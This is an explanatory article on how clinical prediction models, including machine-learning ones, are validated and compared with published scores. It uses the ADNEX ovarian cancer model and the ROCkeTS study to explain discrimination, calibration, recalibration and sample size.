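# Validating clinical machine-learning models: comparison with published scores and the choice of measures clinicians know

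## What it means to validate a clinical prediction model

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates the probability that a patient has a condition or will develop one. The outcome it predicts, such as cancer, a broken hip or death, is called the event. Diagnostic models estimate the probability that an event is already present, such as whether a tumour is malignant, while prognostic models estimate the probability of a future event, such as death within a month. Doctors use these estimates to help decide whom to test further and whom to treat. Two well-known examples are the Framingham risk score, for cardiovascular disease, and FRAX, for fractures caused by osteoporosis.

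The simplest models are point scores that a doctor can add up at the bedside. *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, a British study of 57,824 patients, presents one called the 4C Mortality Score. It gives points for eight variables that hospitals commonly record at admission. A total of 0 to 3 points corresponds to a death rate of 1.2%, and a total of 15 or more to 61.5%. Other models are regression equations, which weight each variable and turn the weighted sum into a probability. The most complex are machine-learning models with too many parameters to write out. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* presents Delphi-2M, which adapts the architecture of GPT language models to health records. Its developers trained it on 0.4 million participants in the UK Biobank study to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Extra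 complexity does not always improve predictions much. The 4C researchers also tried machine learning and found only a marginal improvement, and it required many more input variables and an app or website.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, report more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 300 for predicting cardiovascular disease. Very few models reach routine use, and one reason Collins and colleagues give is that developers often fail to evaluate them fairly in the patients they are meant for.

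### Internal and external validation

*The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) defines validation as showing that a model works well enough on patients whose data were not used to build it. Testing on other patients is necessary because a model can overfit, which means it learns chance patterns in the data used to build it that will not recur.

Collins and colleagues demonstrated the size of the problem with data on 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died in hospital within 28 days. They built models from 14 variables, ten of which were noise, using random samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients. They scored each model on the sample used to build it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model built on all the patients scored 0.815. Models built on small samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1, and averaged well above 0.815.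 A developer with one small dataset sees only one of those scores and can't tell how much it overstates the model's performance.

Internal validation estimates how the model would do on new patients from the same population, using only the development data. There are several ways to do it:

- In a random split, the developers build the model on one part of the data and test it on the rest. Collins and colleagues advise against this, because it leaves too few patients for both jobs when the dataset is small and adds no information when the dataset is very large.
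- In cross-validation, they divide the data into, say, ten groups, build a temporary model on nine of them, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each group has served as the test.
- In bootstrapping, they draw many random samples from the data with replacement and rebuild the model on each. The amount by which each rebuilt model does better on its own sample than on the original data is an estimate of the optimism, and they subtract the average from the original model's score.

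External validation tests a finished model on patients from another place, period or setting. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, stress that researchers must apply the model exactly as its developers specified it. Refitting it to the new data would produce a different model. Validation tests reproducibility when the new patients resemble the original ones. If researchers deliberately choose a different population, such as hospital patients for a model developed in general practice, they are testing transportability, and some change in performance is expected.

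*External Validation of the Modified 4C Deterioration Model and 4C Mortality Score* applied a modified version of the mortality score to 527 covid-19 patients in a Swiss hospital, of whom 10.4% died, compared with 32.2% of the patients used to develop the score. The original figures implied death rates of 9.9% in the intermediate-risk group and 31.4% in the high-risk group, but the actual rates were 2.0% and 17.7%. The rate in the very-high-risk group was slightly above the original, but that group had only nine patients. Death rates still rose from each risk group to the next, so the score ranked the risk groups correctly, but its probabilities were too high for most patients.

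Collins and colleagues dislike the phrase "a validated model" because a model may perform well in one hospital and decade but poorly in another, and a study with "validation" in its title may report poor results. The word is also ambiguous, since "validation data" in machine learning often means data used to tune a model during development. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting checklist for prediction studies, therefore uses "evaluation" instead.

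External validation remains less common than internal validation. Of the 1,063 studies in the review *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026), 45% reported only internal validation and 13.2% reported no validation. Only two studies aimed solely to test an existing model.

### The two choices in every validation study

Researchers validating a model have to decide what to compare it with and which performance measures to report. Under the checklist from Collins and colleagues, they should refer to existing models when they explain why theirs is needed. They should also specify every measure they used, including any used to compare models, and explain why they chose it.

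*Fracture Risk Prediction in Adults Over 50 Years Old* (2026) illustrates both decisions. The researchers chose FRAX, a published model, as the baseline for their new models to beat. They randomly split a New York cohort 20 times, each time training the new models on 80% of patients and testing them and FRAX on the other 20%. They then trained final models on the whole cohort and compared them with FRAX on a second cohort, without refitting. To measure how well each model ranked patients by risk, they used the C-index, which extends the usual ranking measure to events that occur over time.

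A different baseline or measure could have changed the conclusion, even with the same patients and models. Working through the basic measures on one set of patients helps show how.

### Counting right and wrong decisions: the ADNEX example

ADNEX is a model for women with an ovarian tumour. Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2024), in *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, describe it as a regression formula with nine inputs. Three are clinical: the woman's age, her blood level of the marker CA125, and whether she is at a specialist cancer centre. The other six come from an ultrasound scan and include the tumour's diameter and the share of it that is solid. The formula gives a probability for a benign tumour and for each of four malignant types. The four malignant probabilities add up to the total probability of malignancy. Its developers built it using data from 5,909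 women at 24 centres in ten countries.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses an external validation of ADNEX as its teaching example. The data cover 894 women who had surgery. The centres recruited them between 2015 and 2019, after the development data were complete. Of these women, 434 had a malignant tumour, so the prevalence, or share of patients with the event, was 49%. The dataset is large for an ADNEX validation study, as the median study had 261 tumours.

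The surgeon has to choose between advanced surgery, which suits a cancer, and a more conservative operation. To base that choice on a predicted probability of cancer, the surgeon needs a decision threshold, the probability at or above which they opt for advanced surgery. A commonly recommended threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which divides the 894 women as follows.

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
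|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (probability of 10% or more) | 414 true positives | 164 false positives | 578 |
| Not flagged (below 10%) | 20 false negatives | 296 true negatives | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, here 414 of 434 (95%). Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom it does not flag, here 296 of 460 (64%). Both are calculated from the tumour's true status, which nobody knows when the surgeon has to decide.

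The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the event, here 414 of 578, or 72%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged patients who do not have it, here 296 of 316, or 94%. A woman whom ADNEX has flagged wants to know the PPV, not the sensitivity, although the two are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, here 414 plus 296 out of 894, or 79%.

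These figures depend on the patients as well as on the model. Suppose ADNEX kept the same sensitivity and specificity in a hospital where 28% of tumours were malignant, the median prevalence in the studies eligible for Barreñada and colleagues' pooled analysis. The PPV would fall from 72% to about 51%, and the NPV would rise from 94% to about 97%. In practice, sensitivity tended to be higher and specificity lower in the ADNEX studies where malignancy was more common. Accuracy can also mislead when events are rare. If 5% of patients have cancer, a rule that classifies everyone as healthy is 95% accurate.

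All five measures also depend on the threshold. Lowering it would catch some of the 20 missed cancers but add to the 164 false alarms. Each measure counts a woman with a predicted probability of 11% the same as a woman with 99%.

### Discrimination: does the model rank patients correctly?

Discrimination is how well a model gives higher probabilities to patients with the event than to those without it. The standard measure is the AUROC, also called the AUC or c-statistic, which is calculated without choosing a probability threshold.

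The easiest way to understand it is through pairs. Take one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, and check which of them received the higher probability. If it was the woman with the cancer, the model ranked that pair correctly. With 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours there are 199,640 such pairs, and the AUROC is the share that the model ranks correctly. For ADNEX it was 0.91, or roughly 182,000 pairs. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. (The name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from an equivalent calculation: plot sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve.)

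An AUROC of 0.91 is consistent with the model's results elsewhere. Barreñada and colleagues pooled 21 studies of the version with the blood marker and found an AUROC of 0.93, with an expected range of 0.85 to 0.98 at a new centre.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of dividing every ADNEX probability by 100. The AUROC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold, so all 434 with cancer would go without advanced surgery.

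### Calibration: are the probabilities right?

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed event rates. If a model gives each of 100 women a 20% probability of cancer, about 20 of them should have it.

The crudest check is the ratio of observed to expected events, or O:E ratio. The 894 ADNEX probabilities add up to about 353 expected cancers, and the surgeons found 434. The ratio is 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than ADNEX predicted, and its probabilities were on average too low for these women.

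The calibration slope measures whether a model's predicted probabilities are spread too widely or too narrowly. Statisticians calculate it by fitting a new regression in the validation data, with the model's prediction on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event) as the only input. The slope is the coefficient on that input. A slope of 1 means that the spread is right, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, a typical sign of overfitting. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of 25%. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.05, so its spread was about right.

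The trouble with ADNEX in these women was therefore mostly that its predicted risks were too low overall. Van Calster and colleagues estimate that they were too low by 0.81 on the log-odds scale. Taken at face value, a predicted risk of 10% meant a real risk of about 20%, which matters a good deal when 10% is the threshold for advanced surgery.

A calibration plot compares predicted probability, on the horizontal axis, with the observed share of events, on the vertical axis, across the whole range of predictions. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Researchers either divide patients into groups, often ten, and plot a point for each, or fit a smooth curve to the individual patients' data. The ADNEX curve lies almost entirely above the diagonal, and the average gap between prediction and observation was about nine percentage points.

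A calibration plot can show errors that a single number misses. When Riley and colleagues tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients, the O:E ratio was 1.01, close to the ideal value of 1. But the calibration slope was 0.72, and the curve showed that the model overestimated risk for patients given a probability above 20%. Plotting only grouped points would have hidden much of that error.

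### Why the choice of measures is disputed

ADNEX can look good or mediocre depending on which performance measure is put first, and researchers disagree on which that should be. Of the 47 ADNEX validation studies that Barreñada and colleagues reviewed, 72% reported the AUROC, 66% reported sensitivity and specificity at the 10% threshold, and 9% reported calibration. Some researchers think a study should use the measures clinicians already know, since a result they cannot read will not help them. Others prefer proper measures, on which no wrong set of probabilities can be expected to beat the correct ones. Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy at a clinical threshold are not proper. A third view is that a model should be judged by the decisions it changes, for example by its net benefit, which credits true positives and deducts false positives according to the harm they do. *Evaluation of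 performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) compares 32 measures and describes the advice in the medical, statistical and machine-learning literature as unclear and at times contradictory.

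## The case for testing a new model against the published score, on the same patients

Clinicians already have a score for most of the conditions that new models predict. British hospitals, for example, use the Risk of Malignancy Index (RMI) to decide which women with a suspicious ovarian mass should see a specialist cancer team. RMI dates from 1990 and can be worked out on paper. The doctor multiplies the woman's CA125 level by 1 if she is premenopausal or 3 if she is postmenopausal, and then by 0, 1 or 3 depending on how many of five warning signs appear on her ultrasound scan. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the National Health Service, recommends referral at a score of 250 or more. NICE's *Tests in secondary care to identify people at high risk* says that newer tests such as ADNEX "show promise" but need more research.

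A hospital thinking of replacing RMI needs to know how many more cancers the new model would catch and how many more healthy women it would flag. The new model's accuracy alone doesn't show this. Van Calster and colleagues point out that no AUROC value marks a model as useful. Suppose a developer reports an AUROC of 0.85 for a new ovarian cancer model. RMI had the same AUROC in *Diagnostic tests for ovarian cancer in premenopausal women with non-specific symptoms (ROCkeTS)* (Sundar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with ADNEX and several other tests on premenopausal women at 23 UK hospitals.

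Changing to a new model also takes time and effort, and the gain has to be large enough to justify them. The ROCkeTS sonographers needed a day of in-person training, online teaching and a formal exam before they could describe scans in the terms ADNEX requires.

Comparison with a published score matters even more when the new model is complex. Van Smeden, Heinze and colleagues (2022), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence-based prediction models for cardiovascular disease*, accept that AI can improve predictions but say nobody should assume that it will in a particular application. Their example is a model for ten-year cardiovascular risk, which developers might compare with the Framingham score. Head-to-head comparison can also prevent wasted work. Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*,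 report around 60 models for breast cancer prognosis, most of which use the same set of predictors. If an old score does as well as a new model, perhaps after a small adjustment, the new model is unnecessary.

### Why figures from separate studies cannot be compared

A model's AUROC depends on how varied the patients are, even when its probabilities are perfect. Comparing the new model's AUROC with the one an earlier paper reported for the old score takes less work than testing both on the same patients, but any difference may be due to the patients.

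Even a formula that gives every patient exactly the right probability can have different AUROCs in two hospitals with the same prevalence. In one hospital, half the patients have a 10% risk of the event and half have a 90% risk, so prevalence is 50%. Nine in ten patients with the event then come from the high-risk half, and nine in ten without it come from the low-risk half. Among pairs of one patient with the event and one without, the formula ranks 81% correctly and ties on another 18%, which count as half, so its AUROC is 0.90. In a second hospital, half the patients have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk. Prevalence is still 50%, but the same calculation gives an AUROC of 0.60. An old score with a published AUROC of 0.60 from the second hospital could therefore be better than a new model with 0.85 from the first.

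PPV varies even more between populations. For ADNEX at the 10% threshold, it was 72% in Van Calster and colleagues' data but 22% in ROCkeTS. ADNEX flagged a smaller share of the women without cancer in ROCkeTS (25% against 36%), but cancer was much rarer there, partly because the researchers counted only invasive cancers that had started in the ovary or nearby tissue.

Pooling many studies does not make scores comparable if each score's studies recruited different women. *Diagnostic Models Combining Clinical Information, Ultrasound and Biochemical Markers for Ovarian Cancer*, a Cochrane review, covers 58 studies and 30,121 patients, 30% of whom had ovarian cancer. According to Sundar and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the review, its figures for premenopausal women came from 17 studies of RMI but only four of ADNEX. Ovarian cancer prevalence in the premenopausal studies averaged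 16% to 27%, compared with 5.7% in the main ROCkeTS cohort.

When a new model and a published score are tested on the same patients, a gap in their performance can't come from one having had easier patients. The size of the gap still depends on the mix of patients, so it can be wider in one hospital than in another.

### Finding the competitors and obtaining their formulas

Researchers should begin with a systematic search for existing models, so that they do not just pick one they know they can beat. Sundar and colleagues searched three databases for studies of the main ovarian tests and found no prospective study that compared all of them on the same women. A sensible shortlist includes the score clinicians currently use and the other published models that have done best in external validation.

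The next step is to get each model's complete formula. For a logistic regression model, that means the weight of every predictor and the intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of risk. With the weights alone, researchers can rank patients and calculate an AUROC, but they can't check calibration. To check the calibration of a model of events over time, they need its baseline risk.

Commercial models can be difficult to test. Van Smeden and colleagues cite a blood test for ovarian cancer that costs $897 per patient, so an external validation could cost more than $400,000 in test fees alone. Some companies also do not disclose their formulas. A developer may therefore have a good reason to leave a competitor out of the comparison, but readers still won't know which model is better.

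### Matching the patients, the outcome and the time horizon

Models should be compared on the patients for whom clinicians would use them, but researchers often include only patients whose diagnosis is certain. Many ovarian masses never need surgery, so a study limited to women who had surgery leaves out many of those a doctor has to assess. *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* compared six models on women managed by either surgery or follow-up. When the outcome after about 12 months of follow-up was uncertain, the researchers estimated it from the other data instead of excluding the woman.

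Which model performs best can depend on how the outcome is defined. The main ROCkeTS analysis counted only primary invasive ovarian cancer, and ADNEX had the highest AUROC, at 0.89. A second analysis also counted borderline tumours and cancers that had spread to the ovary from elsewhere. On that outcome, ADNEX, RMI and ROMA (a score based on two blood markers) all had AUROCs of about 0.81. ADNEX lost its lead even though this outcome is closer to the one its developers had in mind, because its total risk of malignancy includes borderline and secondary tumours.

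The comparison also needs to account for time horizons. A score such as Framingham predicts cardiovascular events over ten years. If researchers have only five years of follow-up, the score will seem to overestimate risk, because many of the events it predicts have not happened yet. A new model trained on the five-year data would look much better calibrated only because it predicts risk over the shorter period.

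The models must also use only what a clinician would know at the moment of prediction. Van Smeden and colleagues describe an AI model intended to predict, before a heart valve procedure, whether the patient would die in hospital. Its inputs included complications that occur after the procedure, such as sepsis and cardiac arrest. It would probably outperform any score limited to preoperative information, but surgeons could not use it before the procedure because they would not yet know those inputs.

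### Missing predictors and missing answers

An old score often needs a measurement that the new dataset lacks for some patients. Excluding those patients is easiest, but they may differ from the rest. In ROCkeTS, 581 of the 799 women in the main analysis had complete data for every test. ADNEX results were missing for 24% of the women without cancer and 6% of those with it.

The usual remedy for missing values is multiple imputation. Researchers replace each missing value with a plausible one predicted from the patient's other data, repeat this to make several complete datasets, and combine the results so that the final interval reflects the uncertainty about the missing values. Sundar and colleagues excluded women with missing results from the main analysis, then repeated it with imputed values and got similar results.

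If nobody in the dataset had a measurement that the published score needs, imputation cannot help. Leaving the term out of the formula or setting it to zero would test a damaged version of the score. Sometimes the developers have published a version without the missing variable, as ADNEX's developers did for CA125. In *Comparison of the Diagnostic Performances of Ultrasound-Based Models for Predicting Malignancy*, the AUROCs of ADNEX with and without CA125 differed by only 0.0002. If no such version exists, it is better to find another dataset.

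Some scores also fail to give an answer for every patient. The IOTA simple rules classify a scan as benign, malignant or inconclusive, and 120 of the 799 ROCkeTS women had an inconclusive result. Sundar and colleagues excluded these women and reported a sensitivity of 75% (24 of 32 cancers) and a specificity of 95%. They warn that this makes the rules look better than they would be in practice, because inconclusive scans tend to be the difficult ones. The excluded women had 15 more cancers. If a doctor treated every inconclusive scan as suspicious, sensitivity would rise to 83% (39 of 47) and specificity would fall to 79%.

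### Measuring the difference

Once every model has a prediction for the same patients, the result to report is the difference between them, with a confidence interval. Separate intervals for each model are not enough. They can overlap even when one model is reliably better, because the two sets of results are correlated: a sample that happens to contain many obvious cancers raises both AUROCs. For two AUROCs, A and B, the variance of the difference is

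Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Testing the new model and the published score on the same patients gives a more precise estimate of the difference between their AUROCs when the two AUROCs are positively correlated. If each has a standard error of 0.03 and their correlation is 0.6, the standard error of the difference is about 0.027. With two separate groups of patients it would be about 0.042, and the study would need roughly two and a half times as many patients per model for the same precision.

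The bootstrap handles the correlation without any formula:

1. Draw a random sample of patients, with replacement, as large as the original dataset.
2. Calculate both models' AUROCs on that sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat this many times. Van Calster and colleagues used 1,000 samples for their ADNEX intervals.
4. Sort the differences and take the values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. These are the ends of the 95% interval.

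Both models have to run on the same resampled patients each time, or the pairing is lost. The same procedure works for differences in sensitivity, calibration or any other measure. For AUROCs, many researchers use DeLong's method, which calculates the interval directly. *Comparison of the Diagnostic Performances* used it for its main result, an AUROC 0.074 higher for ADNEX than for RMI, with an interval from 0.039 to 0.109. This is much more informative than two separate AUROCs, because even the lower end of the interval favours ADNEX.

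McNemar's test is a simple paired test for sensitivity and specificity that uses only the patients on whom the two models disagree. Some studies also report the net reclassification improvement, which is based on how many patients the new model moves to a better or worse risk category. Binuya and colleagues found that recent guidance advises against the overall version of this measure.

All these intervals treat the models as fixed. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, argue that readers should also consider how much the model might have differed had it been developed on another sample of patients. They split the variance of each performance measure into a part due to the model and a part due to the validation sample. In their case study, the model accounted for 12% of the variance of the Brier score, a measure of overall prediction error,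 and 78% of the variance of the calibration slope. A hospital choosing between two fixed formulas can reasonably rely on the ordinary interval, but that interval is not enough to support a researcher's claim that a new modelling method is better than an old one.

### How many events a comparison needs

The precision of a comparison depends heavily on the number of events, not just the number of patients. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, tested six published models on samples of different sizes and advised at least 100 events, ideally 200 or more. Many researchers still use this rule.

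Current methods calculate the sample size from the precision the researchers want. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) give the calculations for an external validation study in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*. In outline, researchers state the prevalence they expect, how widely they expect the predictions to spread, and how narrow they want each confidence interval to be. They then calculate the sample size needed for each measure they will report and recruit enough patients to meet the largest.

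The O:E ratio is the easiest case. The variance of its logarithm is approximately (1 − φ) / (nφ), where n is the number of patients and φ is the prevalence. The required number of patients is therefore

n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²),

where SE is the standard error the researchers are aiming for. Suppose they expect a ratio of 1 and want an interval from about 0.9 to 1.11, which means a standard error of about 0.054. With a prevalence of 49%, as in Van Calster and colleagues' ADNEX data, they need about 360 patients, of whom about 176 will have the event. With a prevalence of 5.7%, as in ROCkeTS, they need about 5,700 patients and 326 events. A rule of 100 events would be too low in both cases, and 200 would be enough in only one of them.

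When a measure has no simple sample-size formula, researchers can simulate artificial patients, calculate the measure and its interval, and increase the sample until the interval is narrow enough. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found this more reliable than rules of thumb. Simulation also suits head-to-head comparisons because it can include the correlation between the two models.

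ROCkeTS shows how difficult it can be to get enough events. Sundar and colleagues expected 10% of premenopausal women to have ovarian cancer and planned for about 100 cancers among 1,000 women. An interim analysis found a prevalence of 3%, which would let them estimate specificity but not compare sensitivities. From June 2018 they recruited only women due to have surgery, among whom cancer was more common, and ended with 88 cancers among 1,211 women. Because the later recruits differed from the earlier ones, they based the main analysis on the earlier group, which had only 49 cancers. The interval for ADNEX's AUROC in that group was 0.83 to 0.96, more than three times as wide as in Van Calster and colleagues' data, which had 434 cancers.

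### Three ways to treat the old score

Researchers can test the old score exactly as published, recalibrate it to the new population, or refit it. Each option answers a different question.

| Treatment | What changes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| As published | Nothing | Whether the new model beats the score clinicians have now |
| Recalibrated | The probabilities, but not the ranking | Whether the new model beats the old score after a cheap local adjustment |
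| Refitted | The weight of every predictor | Whether the new model beats the old score's choice of predictors |

The score as published is the right comparison for a hospital that uses it unaltered. But a score from another country or decade may do badly only because its probabilities are too high or too low overall, and recalibration can correct that.

The standard method is logistic recalibration, which uses the same regression as the calibration slope. Researchers fit this equation in local data, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds:

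logit(p_new) = α + β × logit(p_old).

The intercept α moves all the predictions up or down, and β spreads them out or draws them together. When the regression estimates both, β is the calibration slope. If the spread is already about right, researchers can fix β at 1 and estimate only α.

For ADNEX in Van Calster and colleagues' data, the spread of predicted risks was about right, so it is probably enough to set α to 0.81 and leave β at 1. A predicted risk of 5% becomes about 11%, and 30% becomes about 49%. The AUROC stays at 0.91, but the choice of surgery changes for some women. The recalibrated model flags more women, both with and without cancer, because a woman now reaches the 10% threshold if the original formula gave her 4.7% or more.

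Recalibration cannot fix a model's poor ranking of patients by risk. Binuya and colleagues report that some methodologists therefore consider poor discrimination a worse fault than poor calibration. Van Smeden and colleagues also note that a model with regulatory approval may need new approval after an update such as recalibration.

RMI gives only a point total, so it has no probabilities to recalibrate. Researchers can still turn each total into a probability by fitting a logistic regression with the total, or its logarithm, as the input. Sundar and colleagues did not do this, and said they could not compare RMI with the other models by decision curve analysis because it lacks probabilities.

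Refitting goes further, because researchers keep the old score's predictors but estimate all their weights again. The result is a new model, so beating it is weak evidence about the published score. Refitting does help show where an improvement comes from. For example, if a neural network beats a refitted regression on the same predictors, the gain is due to the algorithm. Refitting is also the fair way to test a new marker. To find out what the tumour marker Ki-67 adds to PREDICT, a breast cancer model, researchers could fit the model with and without the marker on the same data.

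### Why recalibrating only one side is unfair

Suppose someone adds 0.81 to every log-odds value from ADNEX and presents the result as a new model. In Van Calster and colleagues' 894 women, this copy would have a perfect O:E ratio of 1, compared with 1.23 for the original. At the 10% threshold, it would miss no more cancers than the original and probably fewer. A paper could report these as improvements, although the copy has no information that ADNEX lacks except a constant estimated from the same women.

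When developers train a new model on one hospital's patients and compare it with a published score on other patients from that hospital, the new model has an advantage. Training has fitted it to the local prevalence and ways of measuring, while the published score was developed elsewhere. In the New York fracture study, the new models had this advantage over FRAX in the first cohort, and the second cohort was a fairer test.

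The comparison can also unfairly favor the old score, if researchers recalibrate it on the test patients and leave the new model alone. They can make the comparison fair by running both models unaltered on patients from a place where neither was developed, or by recalibrating both on the same local data. The patients used for recalibration should not also be the test patients, because the O:E ratio and calibration slope would then both equal 1 whatever the model.

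### ADNEX against ROMA

ROCkeTS lets us compare two newer models, ADNEX and ROMA, with RMI. ADNEX relies mostly on ultrasound. ROMA, the Risk of Malignancy Algorithm, needs only a blood sample. It combines CA125 with a second marker, human epididymis protein 4, and uses different thresholds before and after menopause. Neither model was developed on these patients, and Sundar and colleagues did not recalibrate either one. The table gives results for primary invasive cancer in the main cohort, at each test's primary threshold.

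| | RMI (250) | ROMA (11.4%) | ADNEX (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a result | 672 | 750 | 617 |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity | 43% (20 of 47) | 79% (38 of 48) | 89% (41 of 46) |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 73% | 75% |
| PPV | 48% | 17% | 22% |
| NPV | 95.7% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

RMI misses more than half the cancers. Both newer models detect far more, but they also flag more women who do not have cancer. Among the women who had both an RMI and an ADNEX result, ADNEX flagged a net 22 more of the 46 cancers than RMI did, and a net 121 more of the 571 women without cancer. In a slightly different group, ROMA flagged a net 17 more of 46 cancers than RMI did, and a net 139 more of 590 women without cancer.

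Much of this improvement comes from the thresholds. RMI's AUROC was as high as ROMA's, so the two ranked the women about equally well. ROMA's much higher sensitivity must therefore come mostly from a threshold that flags more women. A lower RMI threshold would also have caught more cancers and raised more false alarms. Only ADNEX had a higher AUROC than RMI, by 0.04.

Of the two newer models, ADNEX looks better, with a higher AUROC and, at these thresholds, higher sensitivity and specificity. But the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Sundar and colleagues compared each model with RMI but not with the other, so they gave no interval for the difference between ADNEX and ROMA. The two AUROCs come from partly different women, and their intervals overlap widely (0.83 to 0.96 for ADNEX and 0.77 to 0.92 for ROMA). In the comparisons with RMI, ADNEX's advantage over ROMA amounts to five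 cancers. ADNEX also no longer has the higher AUROC when borderline and secondary tumours count as cancers. More women had a ROMA result (94% against 77%) because ROMA does not depend on a specialised scan.

Sundar and colleagues recommend that ADNEX at the 10% threshold replace RMI. Their data support this if missing fewer cancers is worth the extra false alarms. It is much less certain that ADNEX is better than ROMA for these women. A bootstrap interval for the difference, in the women who had both results, would help to settle this. Ben Van Calster, who co-wrote the study, also led the paper that introduced ADNEX, whereas Binuya and colleagues' review recommends external validation by independent researchers where possible.

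### What TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI say about comparisons

TRIPOD+AI, one of two guidelines that cover this kind of study, is a reporting checklist. Under it, researchers should cite existing models, justify their measures, and state how they calculated each model's predictions, for example from a formula or from code. They should describe any recalibration and report the updated model and its performance. Performance estimates need confidence intervals, and a validation study should compare its patients with those used to develop the model. Developers should publish enough detail for others to run their model, which makes later head-to-head comparisons possible. But Collins and colleagues state that the checklist does not prescribe how to evaluate a model, so a study can follow every item without testing a competing model.

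PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging the quality of a study and the risk that its results are biased. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) present it in *PROBAST+AI* as the replacement for a 2019 version. It has 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was evaluated, grouped under participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, reviewers answer on a scale from yes to no, and any "no" or "probably no" in the evaluation part signals a high risk of bias for that group of questions.

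Reviewers consider the comparator earlier, when they define the question they want a study to answer, and none of the four groups covers it. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the tool, defined its question by population, model, comparator, outcome, timing and setting. A study that leaves out the old score can therefore get a good rating for bias and still be of little use to a hospital choosing between two models.

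Running both models on the same patients doesn't guarantee a sound study. *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* pooled 11 studies that did so, covering 8,271 tumours. The reviewers rated most of the studies at high risk of bias using the original PROBAST.

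## Does beating a published score show that a new model is better?

A new model can beat a published score on the same patients and still be no advance if the score was easy to beat. For example, general heart surgery scores underestimate deaths among patients who have surgery for acute type A aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, so researchers have developed scores specifically for these patients. But developers often compare a new model only with EuroSCORE II, one of the two most widely used general scores, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in heart surgery by Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026). A harder test would be comparison with GERAADA, a dissection score that uses nine preoperative variables and has been validated in Europe, Asia and the United States.

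### Why published scores can be easy to beat

Many published scores are old. Care improves over time, so a score fitted to past patients tends to overestimate the risk of current ones. *An In-Hospital Mortality Risk Model for Patients Undergoing Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting*, which presents a Chinese model, argues that most existing scores rely on data from 10 to 20 years ago.

Published scores were developed in a different population from the new model. For example, according to the meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Cardiovascular Disease Prediction Models*, the Framingham score may overestimate risk by 50% in non-White populations.

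Researchers sometimes also use a score to predict something it was not meant for. Doctors use CHA2DS2-VASc to estimate stroke risk in people who already have atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In *Machine learning‐based prediction of atrial fibrillation in patients with atrial high‐rate episodes*, Askarinejad, Bucci and colleagues (2025) used it as one of five baselines for predicting which of 100 patients with pacemakers or similar devices would develop atrial fibrillation.

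Bedside scores also tend to use few variables. NEWS2, which English hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, relies on vital signs such as pulse and breathing rate. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration*, which presents a rival model, points out that NEWS2 leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results. A model that includes these has more information to work with, whatever its algorithm.

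A widely used score can perform poorly in a narrow group of patients. The Caprini score estimates the risk of blood clots after surgery and gives many points for age and injury. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Development, internal testing, and external validation of an interpretable machine-learning model*, used it as the baseline for a model that predicts clots in patients aged 65 or over who had surgery for a broken kneecap. All of them were old and injured, and about half scored between 9 and 11 points. With so little spread, the score did not separate them well by risk (AUROC 0.687).

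Duan and colleagues' results also show how much a new model can gain from being tested at the hospital where it was trained. On held-out patients from that hospital, their model had an AUROC of 0.927, 0.240 above the Caprini score's. At a second hospital, the model's AUROC fell to 0.838 while the Caprini score's barely changed, so the lead shrank to 0.153. This is still large, though only 38 patients at the second hospital had a clot.

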